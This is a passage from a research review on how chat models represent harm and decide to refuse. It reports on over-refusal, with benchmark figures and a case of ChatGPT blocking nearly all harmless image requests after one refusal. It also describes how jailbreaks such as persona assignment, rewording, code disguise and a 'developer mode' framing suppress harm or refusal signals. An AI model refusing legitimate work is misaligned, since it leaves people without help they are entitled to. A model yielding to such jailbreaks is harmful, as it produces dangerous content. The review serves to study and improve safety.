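At the request's last token, harmful requests that the model answered mostly fell in the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused mostly fell in the harmless group. At the last template token, answered harmful requests instead fell with answered harmless ones, and refused harmless requests with refused harmful ones. Requests therefore seem to be grouped by whether they are harmful at the first position and by whether the model will refuse them at the second. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2.

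The researchers also checked the tokens just before and between these two positions. Only the request's last token sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in all three models.

Zhao and colleagues looked for answered harmful requests separately at each position, and models answer many more plainly harmful requests when the template tokens are missing. The two results may therefore come from different requests, which weakens the comparison. A second analysis of Llama 2 avoids this problem by plotting each request's score at the first position against its score at the second, averaged over all layers. Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still had a positive harmfulness score, and the harmless requests it refused had low scores.

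### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues next took a harmfulness direction from the request's last token and a refusal direction from the last template token. On Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer made the model refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

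Both directions can cause refusal, so researchers can't tell them apart using ordinary requests. The reply inversion task addresses this by adding a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the correct answer is an agreeable word for a harmful request and a word that resembles a refusal for a harmless one.

| Request and change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
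|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, direction added | Answer shifts from "No" to "Certainly" | Answer mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful request, direction subtracted | Answer shifts from "Certainly" to "No" | Answer mostly stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, even though this meant giving a less refusal-like answer. The refusal direction did not.

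The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. If the refusal direction only makes words like "No" more likely, adding it can't change an answer that is already "No". Subtracting it on harmless requests is a more informative test. The model then tended to answer "Certainly", whereas subtracting a direction that represented harm should have made "No" even more likely. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect the kind of word the model opens with, regardless of what that word means in context.

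Zhao and colleagues also applied the two interventions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the extra question. Adding the refusal direction to those tokens alone had almost no effect, so they added it to every token, including those in the template. This fits the idea that refusal forms late, but it means the comparison varied both the direction and the tokens it was added to.

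Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later found, in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, that steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's replies and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. In a stricter version of the test, with equal-sized pushes and a random direction for comparison, steering along the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and even pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence for a harmfulness direction is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

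### How general is the harmfulness direction?

The harmfulness direction seems to combine several kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated a separate harmfulness direction for each category of harmful request in Qwen2. The one for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89.

They then used the reply inversion task on harmful requests from that category and subtracted different harmfulness directions. Subtracting the category's own direction made the model answer "No" every time, as did subtracting the one for adult content. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and the average over all categories was 52%. The model apparently represents different harms differently but prepares much the same refusal for all of them.

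Further training can change whether a model refuses while leaving its representation of harm almost intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores at the request's last token hardly changed. A developer could therefore use the score to detect harmful requests even after such training.

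The researchers built a detector of this kind and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text. On persuasively reworded harmful requests that Qwen2 had answered, the detector caught 75.0% and Llama Guard caught 17.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages from a different source, the Qwen2 detector caught 34.0% of the unsafe messages and Llama Guard caught 47.2%. The detector used only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and its results on another unfamiliar set improved greatly when the researchers added a few dozen examples from the relevant category. This improvement would be expected if the direction depends on which harms the examples cover.

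### What the refusal decision uses

A model's decision to refuse a request may depend on only a few of the many facts it represents about that request. Reblitz-Richardson examined this in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released versions from throughout training. He compared refusal with moral judgement, the ability to tell right from wrong in short scenarios.

The directions for moral content had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training did not change them. But the closest thing to a refusal direction in the base model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the one in the finished chat model, compared with about 0.07 expected by chance. Post-training therefore seems to build most of the refusal direction, whereas the persona vectors described in an earlier section appear very early in pretraining.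 Consistent with this, Marks and colleagues found that several of the features that appear only after post-training relate to refusal.

The refusal direction is found in the activations at a template token just before the reply. In the four models Reblitz-Richardson tested, activations at this token vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens in the request. Most of what the model represents about the request has to pass through this bottleneck to affect the reply's first word.

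To find out which moral information affects refusal, he made 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgements. He copied part of the activation from one request into the other and compared the effect with that of copying the whole activation. Copying the 16 leading moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the full effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to respond to a fairly simple signal of harm, and adding other moral information makes little difference.

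This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only 42 pairs, and one estimate of the gap between refusal and judgement was compatible with no difference. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, so there was little refusal to explain. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on much broader moral content. Removing the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to 60%, but had almost no effect on OLMo's. A fix that works for one model's refusals may therefore fail or do damage in another.

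### One refusal direction or several?

Later work has found more than one direction that controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each type had its own direction, but adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal.

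Many of these studies use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = φ(Wₑh + bₑ), and h ≈ W_d f + b_d

The first step turns the activation *h* into feature strengths *f*, most of which are zero, and the second rebuilds *h* from *f*. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers label the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

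*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses this tool to identify a core of features common to all the types of refusal and others that shape the style of particular refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2 9B, removing the features aligned with one category reduced refusal mainly in that category. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) found evidence in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B of backup features that stay inactive until others are suppressed. A feature can therefore look irrelevant when researchers remove it alone, yet still be able to sustain refusal. The mechanism may also involve more than one direction, even if changing a single direction is enough to control refusal.

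### What fails when a model answers a harmful request?

A jailbreak could work by making the request look harmless to the model, or by weakening the link between harm and refusal. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found evidence for the first explanation. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests with two Vicuna models, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words, so that the direction was less likely to reflect differences in vocabulary.

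In most of the models, successful jailbreaks made the activations less similar to this direction. The drop in similarity was largest in Vicuna 13B and smallest in MPT 7B. However, jailbreaks that caused larger drops were not reliably more successful. One type worked on 97% of requests to Qwen with a fairly small drop. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and conclude that reduced similarity to the harmfulness direction may not be the only mechanism.

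They also found signs that different types of jailbreak share a common component. For each type, they calculated the average change it made to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other successful jailbreaks. This lowered the average success rate from 100% to below 14% in every case, while subtracting a random change of the same size lowered it to between 57% and 71%. The common component could make requests seem less harmful to the model, but it could equally weaken refusal.

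Zhao and colleagues found more support for the second explanation. Persuasive rewording sometimes gave a harmful request a negative harmfulness score. With adversarial suffixes and role-play templates, the refusal score was generally negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high.

Differences in method explain much of this disagreement. Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness at the template token that marks the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that such tokens mainly represent refusal, so some of the "reduced harmfulness" may be reduced refusal. Ball and colleagues anticipated this problem and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the request's tokens. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B but did not disappear, so the choice of position can't fully explain them.

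The choice of layer may also matter. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and separated in the late layers. Ball and colleagues used middle layers, where the two directions could be harder to distinguish.

The groups also measured different things, so both findings can be true of the same request. Ball and colleagues measured how far the harm signal fell, while Zhao and colleagues tested whether it still looked more harmful than harmless. Suppose the similarity with the harmfulness direction is 0.4 for a plainly harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. If a jailbreak lowers the harmful request's similarity to 0.25, the signal has fallen by more than a third but is still closer to the harmful value.

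Some of the disagreement is probably real, because jailbreaks differ. Chua and colleagues measured both directions in the same model, before it wrote any of its reply, for one example of each of three kinds of jailbreak:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

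These results are for successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen 2.5 7B behaved similarly. A single explanation for all jailbreaks is therefore unlikely. The second row is puzzling because the model gave a harmful answer even though the refusal signal was present. A strong signal along this direction evidently doesn't guarantee refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) likewise reports that, once a reply has begun, a single direction predicts refusal less accurately than a classifier that uses the whole activation.

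Chua and colleagues also used the two directions for a defence. For harmful requests, they added a penalty to the training loss:

max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂)

Here p₁ is the similarity with the harmfulness direction at the request's last token, p₂ is the similarity with the refusal direction at the template token, and *m* is the level that both should reach. The penalty is zero only when both signals are strong. A matching penalty discourages both signals on harmless requests, and similar penalties apply during the reply. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen. The training also included ordinary refusal examples, so we can't tell from these totals how much the penalties contributed.

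### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues that a single explanation for all jailbreaks misses too much, because the cause may depend on both the jailbreak and the kind of harm. Its method, LOCA, looks for the smallest set of changes that restores refusal in a particular case.

LOCA compares the activations for a successful jailbreak with those for the original request, which the model refused. It then makes one change at a time, to one token and along one sparse-autoencoder feature. For each possible change, it estimates

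effect = (gradient · v) × ((h₀ − h) · v)

where *v* is the feature's direction, *h* the jailbreak's activation and *h₀* the matching activation from the refused request. The gradient measures how a small move would alter the gap between the two predictions for the first reply token. The second factor is the distance the change would move the activation. LOCA makes the change that should narrow the gap most, recalculates, and repeats.

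In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed about six changes on average to restore the original first token, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. In early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the request, but in middle layers it shifted towards template tokens and punctuation. This independently supports the view that the model first processes the request's content and then builds up a tendency to refuse near the start of the reply.

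Kumar and Ahuja studied one jailbreak in detail, a request about illegal firearms framed as a special developer mode. They restored refusal with two changes in a middle layer, strengthening a feature that normally responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for code. In an early layer they needed five changes, and they could not explain why the last one strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

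The study provides stronger evidence that a few changes can restore refusal than that causes differ from case to case. It largely assumes the second claim, and one worked example can't establish how much the causes vary. The features changed to restore refusal also may not be the ones the jailbreak disrupted, especially if models have backup features. And the study measured success mainly by the first token, which can match the start of a refusal even when the rest of the reply is harmful.

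Researchers could test this more directly by taking many jailbreaks of the same model and restoring only the harmfulness signal in one run and only the refusal signal in another. If restoring the harmfulness signal brought the refusal back, the jailbreak had probably hidden the harm. If the refusal came back only when they restored the refusal signal, the model had represented the harm but failed to act on it. Until researchers run that comparison across models, the mixed account, in which some jailbreaks hide the harm, others weaken the refusal, and some do both, fits the evidence best.

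## When the signs of harm are missing or misleading

The harmfulness direction tracks whether a request looks harmful to the model, and a request can look harmful when it isn't. Its wording may be alarming, the user may have a bad purpose, or a full answer may have bad consequences. These usually go together, but each can occur without the others:

| Request | Wording | Purpose | Consequence of answering |
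|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill the lights in my room?" | Alarming | Harmless | Harmless |
| "Which spell will make my neighbour's roof leak?" | Mild | Harmful | Harmless |
| "Which cleaning products can I mix to get a whiter bath?" | Mild | Harmless | Harmful if the answer names a mixture that gives off poisonous gas |

The model has direct access only to the wording. It has to infer the purpose from the wording and the rest of the context, and the consequence from what it has learned about the world.

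*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) labels each request by whether its background wording suggests risk (*s*) and whether the outcome would be harmful (*o*). A model that follows the wording refuses harmless requests that sound risky (*s* = 1, *o* = 0) and answers harmful requests that don't (*s* = 0, *o* = 1).

The paper calls this "consequence-blindness" and assumes that current safety training causes it. The scheme has no label for purpose, so it can't distinguish two users who send the same words for different reasons.

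### Offensive words are rare in harmful requests

Kim and colleagues counted how many prompts in five test sets were openly toxic, meaning that the classifier Detoxify scored them at least 0.5 for insults, threats, obscenity or a similar category.

| Test set | Openly toxic prompts |
|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts (a subset chosen to be challenging) | 71.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 4.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% |
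| AdvBench | 1.5% |
| HarmBench | 1.5% |

The last four are standard sets of harmful requests. A model that refused only the openly toxic ones would answer at least 96% of each set. But the three small chat models that Zhao and colleagues tested refused nearly all AdvBench requests, so refusal can't depend on offensive words.

A polite request for help counterfeiting money contains no insults, but the word "counterfeit" is a strong clue that the request is harmful. A model could refuse most of the harmful requests in AdvBench by reacting to the vocabulary of dangerous subjects, without predicting what an answer would lead to. Researchers test this with harmless requests that use the same vocabulary.

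### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2024, contains 250 safe requests that a well-calibrated model should answer, many of them worded like harmful ones. Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench, which also measures over-refusal, and they too found substantial rates of it in leading models.

Some small chat models now do well on XSTest. In *ALTSTEER*, a paper on steering refusals, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 93.6% of the 250 safe requests and Qwen2.5 7B answered 96.8%, leaving 16 and 8 unanswered. But strengthening refusal can easily lower these rates. One existing method, SafeSwitch, raised Llama's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 74.9% to 88.8%, but also lowered the share of XSTest requests Llama answered to 78.8%.

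Over-refusal also depends on the task and on how firmly the prompt asks for an answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested older open models on several classification tasks. On a task about offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time, Llama 3 8B 55% and Gemma 2 9B 40% when the prompt left them free not to answer. Refusals varied little with the prompt on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in that task presumably contain far fewer alarming words.

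*RefusalBench* (2026) sent the same biology research prompts to a panel of models, in three tiers: benign, borderline and dual-use (useful for both research and harm). The models refused 30.2% of the prompts outright or indirectly, and partly answered another 15.8%. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from 0.6% (Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Amazon Nova Pro) to 94.9% (Kimi K2.6).

The overall rate includes dual-use prompts that a careful model might well decline, and a rate near zero may only mean that a model refuses almost nothing. The benign tier is a better guide to over-refusal because the researchers wrote all of its prompts as legitimate requests. Three models refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts and 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals didn't rise steadily with risk. Some recent models therefore still over-refuse, even though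 small models can score above 90% on XSTest. Specialist subjects may be harder because ordinary research shares so much vocabulary with misuse.

### The structure of refusal examples

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 90% of chat models' refusals were explicit and only 3% began with an explanation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether examples of such refusals teach models to over-refuse.

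They describe a request *x* as carrying two signals:

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x)

Kim and Kim distinguish what a request means from its surface wording. This distinction is a way of framing the problem, and they don't claim that a network stores the two separately. They hypothesize that a stock refusal in the training examples becomes associated with the surface wording of harmful requests.

To test this, the researchers split each refusal into a statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains the danger. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, changing only the structure of the refusals between versions. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged the replies and counted partial or overcautious answers to harmless requests as failures.

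| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: XSTest requests answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: XSTest requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% | 3% | 57% | 2% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
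| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Rationale only, generic wording | 66% | 2% | 69% | 3% |
| Rationale only, naming the requested act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

The harmful requests in the table are the 100 in MaliciousInstruct. On AdvBench, the rates were between 1% and 6% for every version.

Moving the refusal statement from the start of the reply to the end raised Llama's score on harmless requests by 21 points, although the content was nearly the same. The training loss may explain this. If every refusal starts with "Sorry", the model can predict the opening from any feature that separates the 256 harmful requests from the 1,024 ordinary ones, and wording like "kill" or "blow up" is often enough. But when the reply opens by explaining that counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to use what the user asked to predict even the first few words.

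*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also supports this account, by comparing models trained to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe reply written for each request. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning to give the same output for every input, rather than a response based on the request.

The improvement came with a small increase in harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct. Without the statement, Llama answered six of the 100 harmful requests instead of two, and Mistral answered six instead of none. Differences this small are uncertain, but both models changed in the same direction. On four harder benchmarks that resemble jailbreaks, the average rate of harmful answers was almost the same with and without the statement (21% and 20% for Llama, 16% and 15% for Mistral).

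These were base models with very little safety training. Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety datasets, other model sizes, and examples placed in the context instead of the training data. A commercial model also goes through preference training and reinforcement learning, which could strengthen or undo the effect. Even the best version in the table failed to properly answer about a fifth of the XSTest requests, so the structure of the examples explains much, but not all, of the over-refusal in these models.

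### When an earlier refusal persists

Signs of harm can also remain in the context after the subject has changed. DeVilling (2026), in *The Violation State*, tested this by hand on 14 November 2025 in the web interface of ChatGPT, which identified itself as GPT-5.1. In 30 sessions, he uploaded a watermarked photograph of a room and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT refused, and then refused to generate a clean recreation of the room. He next asked for four unrelated images (a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup) and a short computer program.

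ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 harmless image requests. In ten control sessions, which began directly with the same requests, it wrote the program all 40 times. Requests within a session aren't independent, but the result is just as clear if we count sessions. ChatGPT refused at least three harmless requests in each of the 30 test sessions and none in any of the ten controls.

The cause is much less clear. The control sessions had no uploaded image and no earlier turns, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the refusals from the effects of the photograph or a longer conversation. DeVilling suggests that the product may set a flag after a copyright violation and block images for the rest of the session, or that a safety filter may read the whole conversation and misjudge each new request. A third possibility is that the language model itself continued a pattern of refusing images,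 since its earlier refusals were in the context.

The successful text requests suggest a filter on image generation rather than a general tendency to refuse. In 13 sessions ChatGPT attributed the block to the earlier requests, but a model's explanation of a block is weak evidence about the software around it. DeVilling also reports that the effect didn't fade over about ten minutes. That claim is poorly supported, because he didn't systematically record timing in the first 20 test sessions, and the refusals in his time bands add up to 117 instead of 116. One person ran the whole study on one interface, so other products may behave differently.

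*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a controlled study of text requests, found a much less uniform effect. It tested the same request after different first turns in nine models. After a model refused an unrelated request, compliance with the later request fell in seven models and rose in the two largest Opus models. After a model answered a related, harmless question, compliance fell in all nine. Compliance was higher after a refused request on the same subject than after either of these first turns.

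So a refusal in the context doesn't always make the next refusal more likely, and a harmless exchange can make a model more cautious. The study didn't include a first request that was unrelated to the second and that the model answered, so it can't separate the effect of an earlier refusal from the effect of changing the subject. Still, none of these results resemble the near-total block in DeVilling's sessions, so a product-level filter is a more plausible explanation for his result.

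### When an earlier answer weakens refusal

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case in *OFFTOPICEVAL*. They gave open models system instructions to do a narrow job, such as answering questions about human resources, and to refuse everything else. They then asked off-topic questions from academic exams, some directly and others disguised as part of the job.

In one experiment, the human-resources assistant first accepted a disguised off-topic question. The researchers then measured how often it refused further ones.

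| Model | Direct questions refused, before → after | Disguised questions refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% → 53.0% | 68.9% → 2.8% |
| Phi-4 | 87.6% → 58.7% | 66.7% → 8.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9% → 80.6% | 94.9% → 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.7% → 99.1% | 74.2% → 23.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% → 99.3% | 92.9% → 29.2% |

Refusal of disguised questions fell in all five models. Refusal of direct questions was less affected, and Gemma and Mistral still refused almost all of them. This fits the account that examples in the context are evidence about the speaker, because the model's own reply now shows an assistant that answers off-topic questions. One example was enough to greatly reduce refusal in some models.

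Accepted on-topic questions had a smaller effect. Lei and colleagues asked a banking assistant several of them before an off-topic question. This turned 3% to 6% of refusals into answers in Gemma and Mistral, and none in Qwen-3. When the off-topic questions were disguised, however, acceptance rose with the number of earlier on-topic questions, most sharply in Gemma. A long run of ordinary replies may weaken the influence of the system instructions, although the researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

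None of these questions was harmful, and the models had to refuse them only because of the system instructions. Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests whatever their instructions, so those refusals may be harder to weaken.

Kwon and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence for that. They measured how far Llama 3.1 8B's activations pointed along the refusal direction, averaged over its *L* layers:

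s(x) = (1/L) × Σ cos(hₗ(x), vₗ), over all layers *l*

Here hₗ is the activation at the last token of the context and vₗ is the refusal direction at that layer. *s* was positive for 93.0% of 200 harmful requests sent alone. When a harmless question on a related subject and the model's answer came first, *s* was positive for 89.5%, or seven fewer requests.

These percentages describe an internal signal, and Kwon and colleagues didn't report how many of these requests the model refused. The signal could also stay positive while the reply changes, as happened with some reworded requests in the previous section. A single harmless exchange is also a much weaker test than a reply in which the assistant has already broken its instructions.

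### When users explain a harmless purpose

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps when users explain themselves after an unnecessary refusal. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each a harmless purpose. In their example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and, after a refusal, says the question is for a marketing course. Gemini 3 Flash played the users in 5,970 conversations with 14 models, averaging four replies per conversation.

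For each purpose, the researchers made a checklist of about 18 pieces of harmless information that such a user would need. Another model counted how many of these the replies supplied, and a third model rated every reply for harm from 1 to 5. A conversation was classed as harmful if any reply scored 4 or more.

| Model | Checklist met by first reply | Met when the first message states the purpose | Met after clarification | Met after a conversation without clarification | Harmful at first reply → after clarification |
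|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 31.4% | 18.1% → 51.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% | 24.9% → 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 49.6% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

Stating the purpose in the first message roughly doubled the useful information from these models. They evidently had the information but either withheld it or didn't infer that the user wanted it. Clarifying over several turns produced even more in 13 of the 14 models. Zheng and colleagues conclude that building up context over a conversation works better than giving one full explanation. But several replies have more room than one to cover a checklist, so the comparison favours the longer conversations.

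After a refusal, replies to a follow-up that explained the purpose of the request met 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than the model's average reply. Replies to a follow-up that repeated the request and included its purpose met 14.9 points more, but their harm score rose by 0.84, compared with 0.32 when the follow-up only explained the purpose. Replies to follow-ups that only objected to the refusal or reworded the request were less useful (−7.1 points) and no safer.

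The increase in harmful output varied widely between models. Some of it comes from counting the worst of several replies. If each of four replies independently had Qwen3-Next's first-reply rate of 9.4%, about 33% of its conversations would contain a harmful reply. The measured figure was 65%, so the number of replies can't account for the whole increase. The same calculation gives 28% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but its measured rate was well below that, and it became about as useful as it was when told the purpose at the start.

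A model can't check what users say about themselves, and a malicious user can give the same explanation. Suppose 95% of the people who send an ambiguous request are harmless, so the odds are 19 to 1. If 60% of the harmless users and 30% of the malicious ones would mention a marketing course, the odds after that message are

19 × (0.6/0.3) = 38 to 1

If both groups would give this explanation equally often, the odds stay at 19 to 1 and the explanation isn't evidence of the user's honesty, but it still narrows the question. A marketing student needs to know how celebrities build a recognisable style, and an answer about that would do little to help an impostor. The model can be more helpful without deciding whether to believe the user, as long as it keeps to what the stated purpose requires. The benchmark doesn't test how models treat liars, because every simulated user had a harmless purpose.

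### Judging the reply instead of the request

If the purpose is uncertain and the wording misleading, developers can train a model on what its reply would do. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2025 under the name safe-completion training. The difference from ordinary refusal training can be sketched as two rules for a request *x*:

request-based: refuse if harm(x) > t, otherwise answer

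reply-based: give the most helpful reply *y* for which harm(x, y) ≤ t

Here *t* is the most harm the developer will accept. Under the first rule, the model has to either answer a dual-use biology question or refuse it. Under the second, it can explain the general science and leave out the details that would help someone make a weapon. It would answer the question about cleaning products with a warning about dangerous mixtures instead of refusing or giving a recipe.

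Kwon and colleagues describe this as part of a wider move from short refusals towards safe replies that explain the problem and offer alternatives. They note that training a model to reply this way can be costly and specific to that model, and tried to get similar behaviour by steering activations instead. Their experiment gives an idea of the benefits and risks, but it doesn't test OpenAI's training.

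They used the refusal direction and a second direction for constructive replies. To find the second, they told the model to refuse harmful requests either with an explanation and a safe alternative or with one bare sentence, and subtracted the average activations. They then removed the part that overlapped with the refusal direction. At token *i* of a reply of at most *T* tokens, the strengths of the two directions were

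refusal: a × (1 − √(i/T))  alternative: b × (1 + √(i/T))

For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 1.5, *b* was 1.0 and *T* was 512. At token 128, √(i/T) is 0.5, so the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. The reply starts as a refusal and moves towards something useful.

Over four sets of harmful requests, steering raised the share of Llama's replies that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. The share of these alternatives that contained information that could help with the harmful goal also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a share of all replies, safe alternatives rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, and alternatives with harmful details rose from about 2% to 13%. With the constructive direction alone, a quarter of the alternatives contained harmful details, so starting with a refusal seems to help.

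Steering is a crude method, and the risk of harmful details varies. Without any steering, Qwen2.5 7B offered an alternative in 89.8% of its replies, and only 6.1% of those contained harmful details. The estimates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o judged the replies for the figures above, but when GPT-4o mini checked Llama's replies, it flagged about twice as many as harmful (15.8% against 7.7%). A reply-based rule needs this kind of judgement for every training example. A bare refusal is easy to recognise as safe, but a harmful detail could appear in many more places in a long, helpful reply.

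Existing tests of over-refusal don't suit this approach very well. The XSTest scoring rules that Kwon and colleagues used count a reply that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal. That is reasonable for a harmless request, since the user still didn't get an answer. But for a dual-use request, the rules would count both a reply that meets most of the user's need and one that says only "I can't help with that" as full refusals.

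A model that judges the reply still needs to take the user's purpose into account. Suppose someone asks for a warm birthday message to an elderly neighbour as a first step towards defrauding her. The wording of the request and the message itself are both harmless, so a model could detect the danger only if something else in the context revealed the plan.

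## Why refusal is decided in the first words of a reply

Chat models tend to refuse in the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI test set to two small chat models. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 1.1 7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

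A reply that begins "I cannot" seldom turns into instructions, so the first words largely determine what follows. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing its first few predictions and leaving the rest much as they were. Qi and colleagues call this shallow alignment. Shallow alignment would explain why a model that usually refuses harmful requests will often continue a harmful reply if the start is already written for it. It also fits the finding that the refusal direction appears at the last template token, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply.

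### Base models with a refusal opening

If the opening matters this much, a base model should look far safer when its reply begins with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting two base models' replies with refusal openings, letting the models continue, and having GPT-4 judge the results.

| Start of the reply | Llama 2 7B base, harmful replies | Gemma 7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
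| Nothing added | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With nothing added, the chat versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. So a few words brought the base models close to the chat models without any safety training. The base models must already have learned in pretraining how refusals continue.

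The test counted harmful replies, so a base model that drifted into irrelevant text would have scored as well as one that refused properly. The test also shows only that a shortcut exists. Safety training might change the later predictions too.

### The difference between chat and base models, token by token

To check this, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's at every position in a reply. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another:

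D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ), over all tokens *v* in the vocabulary

Here *P* is the chat model's distribution for the next token and *Q* is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as the chat model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that doesn't. At the start of the reply, the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.10. The divergence is

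0.95 × log(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.90) ≈ 1.99

Thirty tokens later, the two models give some other token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55. The divergence there is only about 0.005.

The researchers paired each HEx-PHI request with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave both models the request and progressively more of that answer. In both the Llama and Gemma families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Post-training had therefore changed the models' response mainly at the very beginning of this text.

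A low divergence at later tokens doesn't prove that the chat model can no longer refuse there, because small differences at many tokens can add up to a large difference in behaviour. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer, the chat model has a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse, while the base model has a 0.1% chance. The divergence at each token is about 0.15, but the chat model has only an 8% chance of getting through 50 tokens without breaking off.

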